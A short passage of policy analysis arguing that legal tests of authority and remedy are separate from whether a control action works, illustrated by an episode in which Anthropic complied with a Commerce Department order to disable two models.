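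Lawyers have better tools than the control model for working out who may decide, by what procedure, and what remedy people have if the decision is wrong. According to *Agency Design and Political Control*, the standard view in law and political science is that Congress and the president keep agencies accountable by choosing their structure and procedures. A required hearing may therefore help Congress and the president control an agency, even as it delays the agency's control over companies.

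The Fable episode shows why effectiveness and legality need separate tests. Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's order and disabled both models, so the control action worked, but that does not establish that the department had the legal power to give the order. An analyst who recommends a faster procedure should therefore record which objections and appeals the old procedure allowed and who would lose them.
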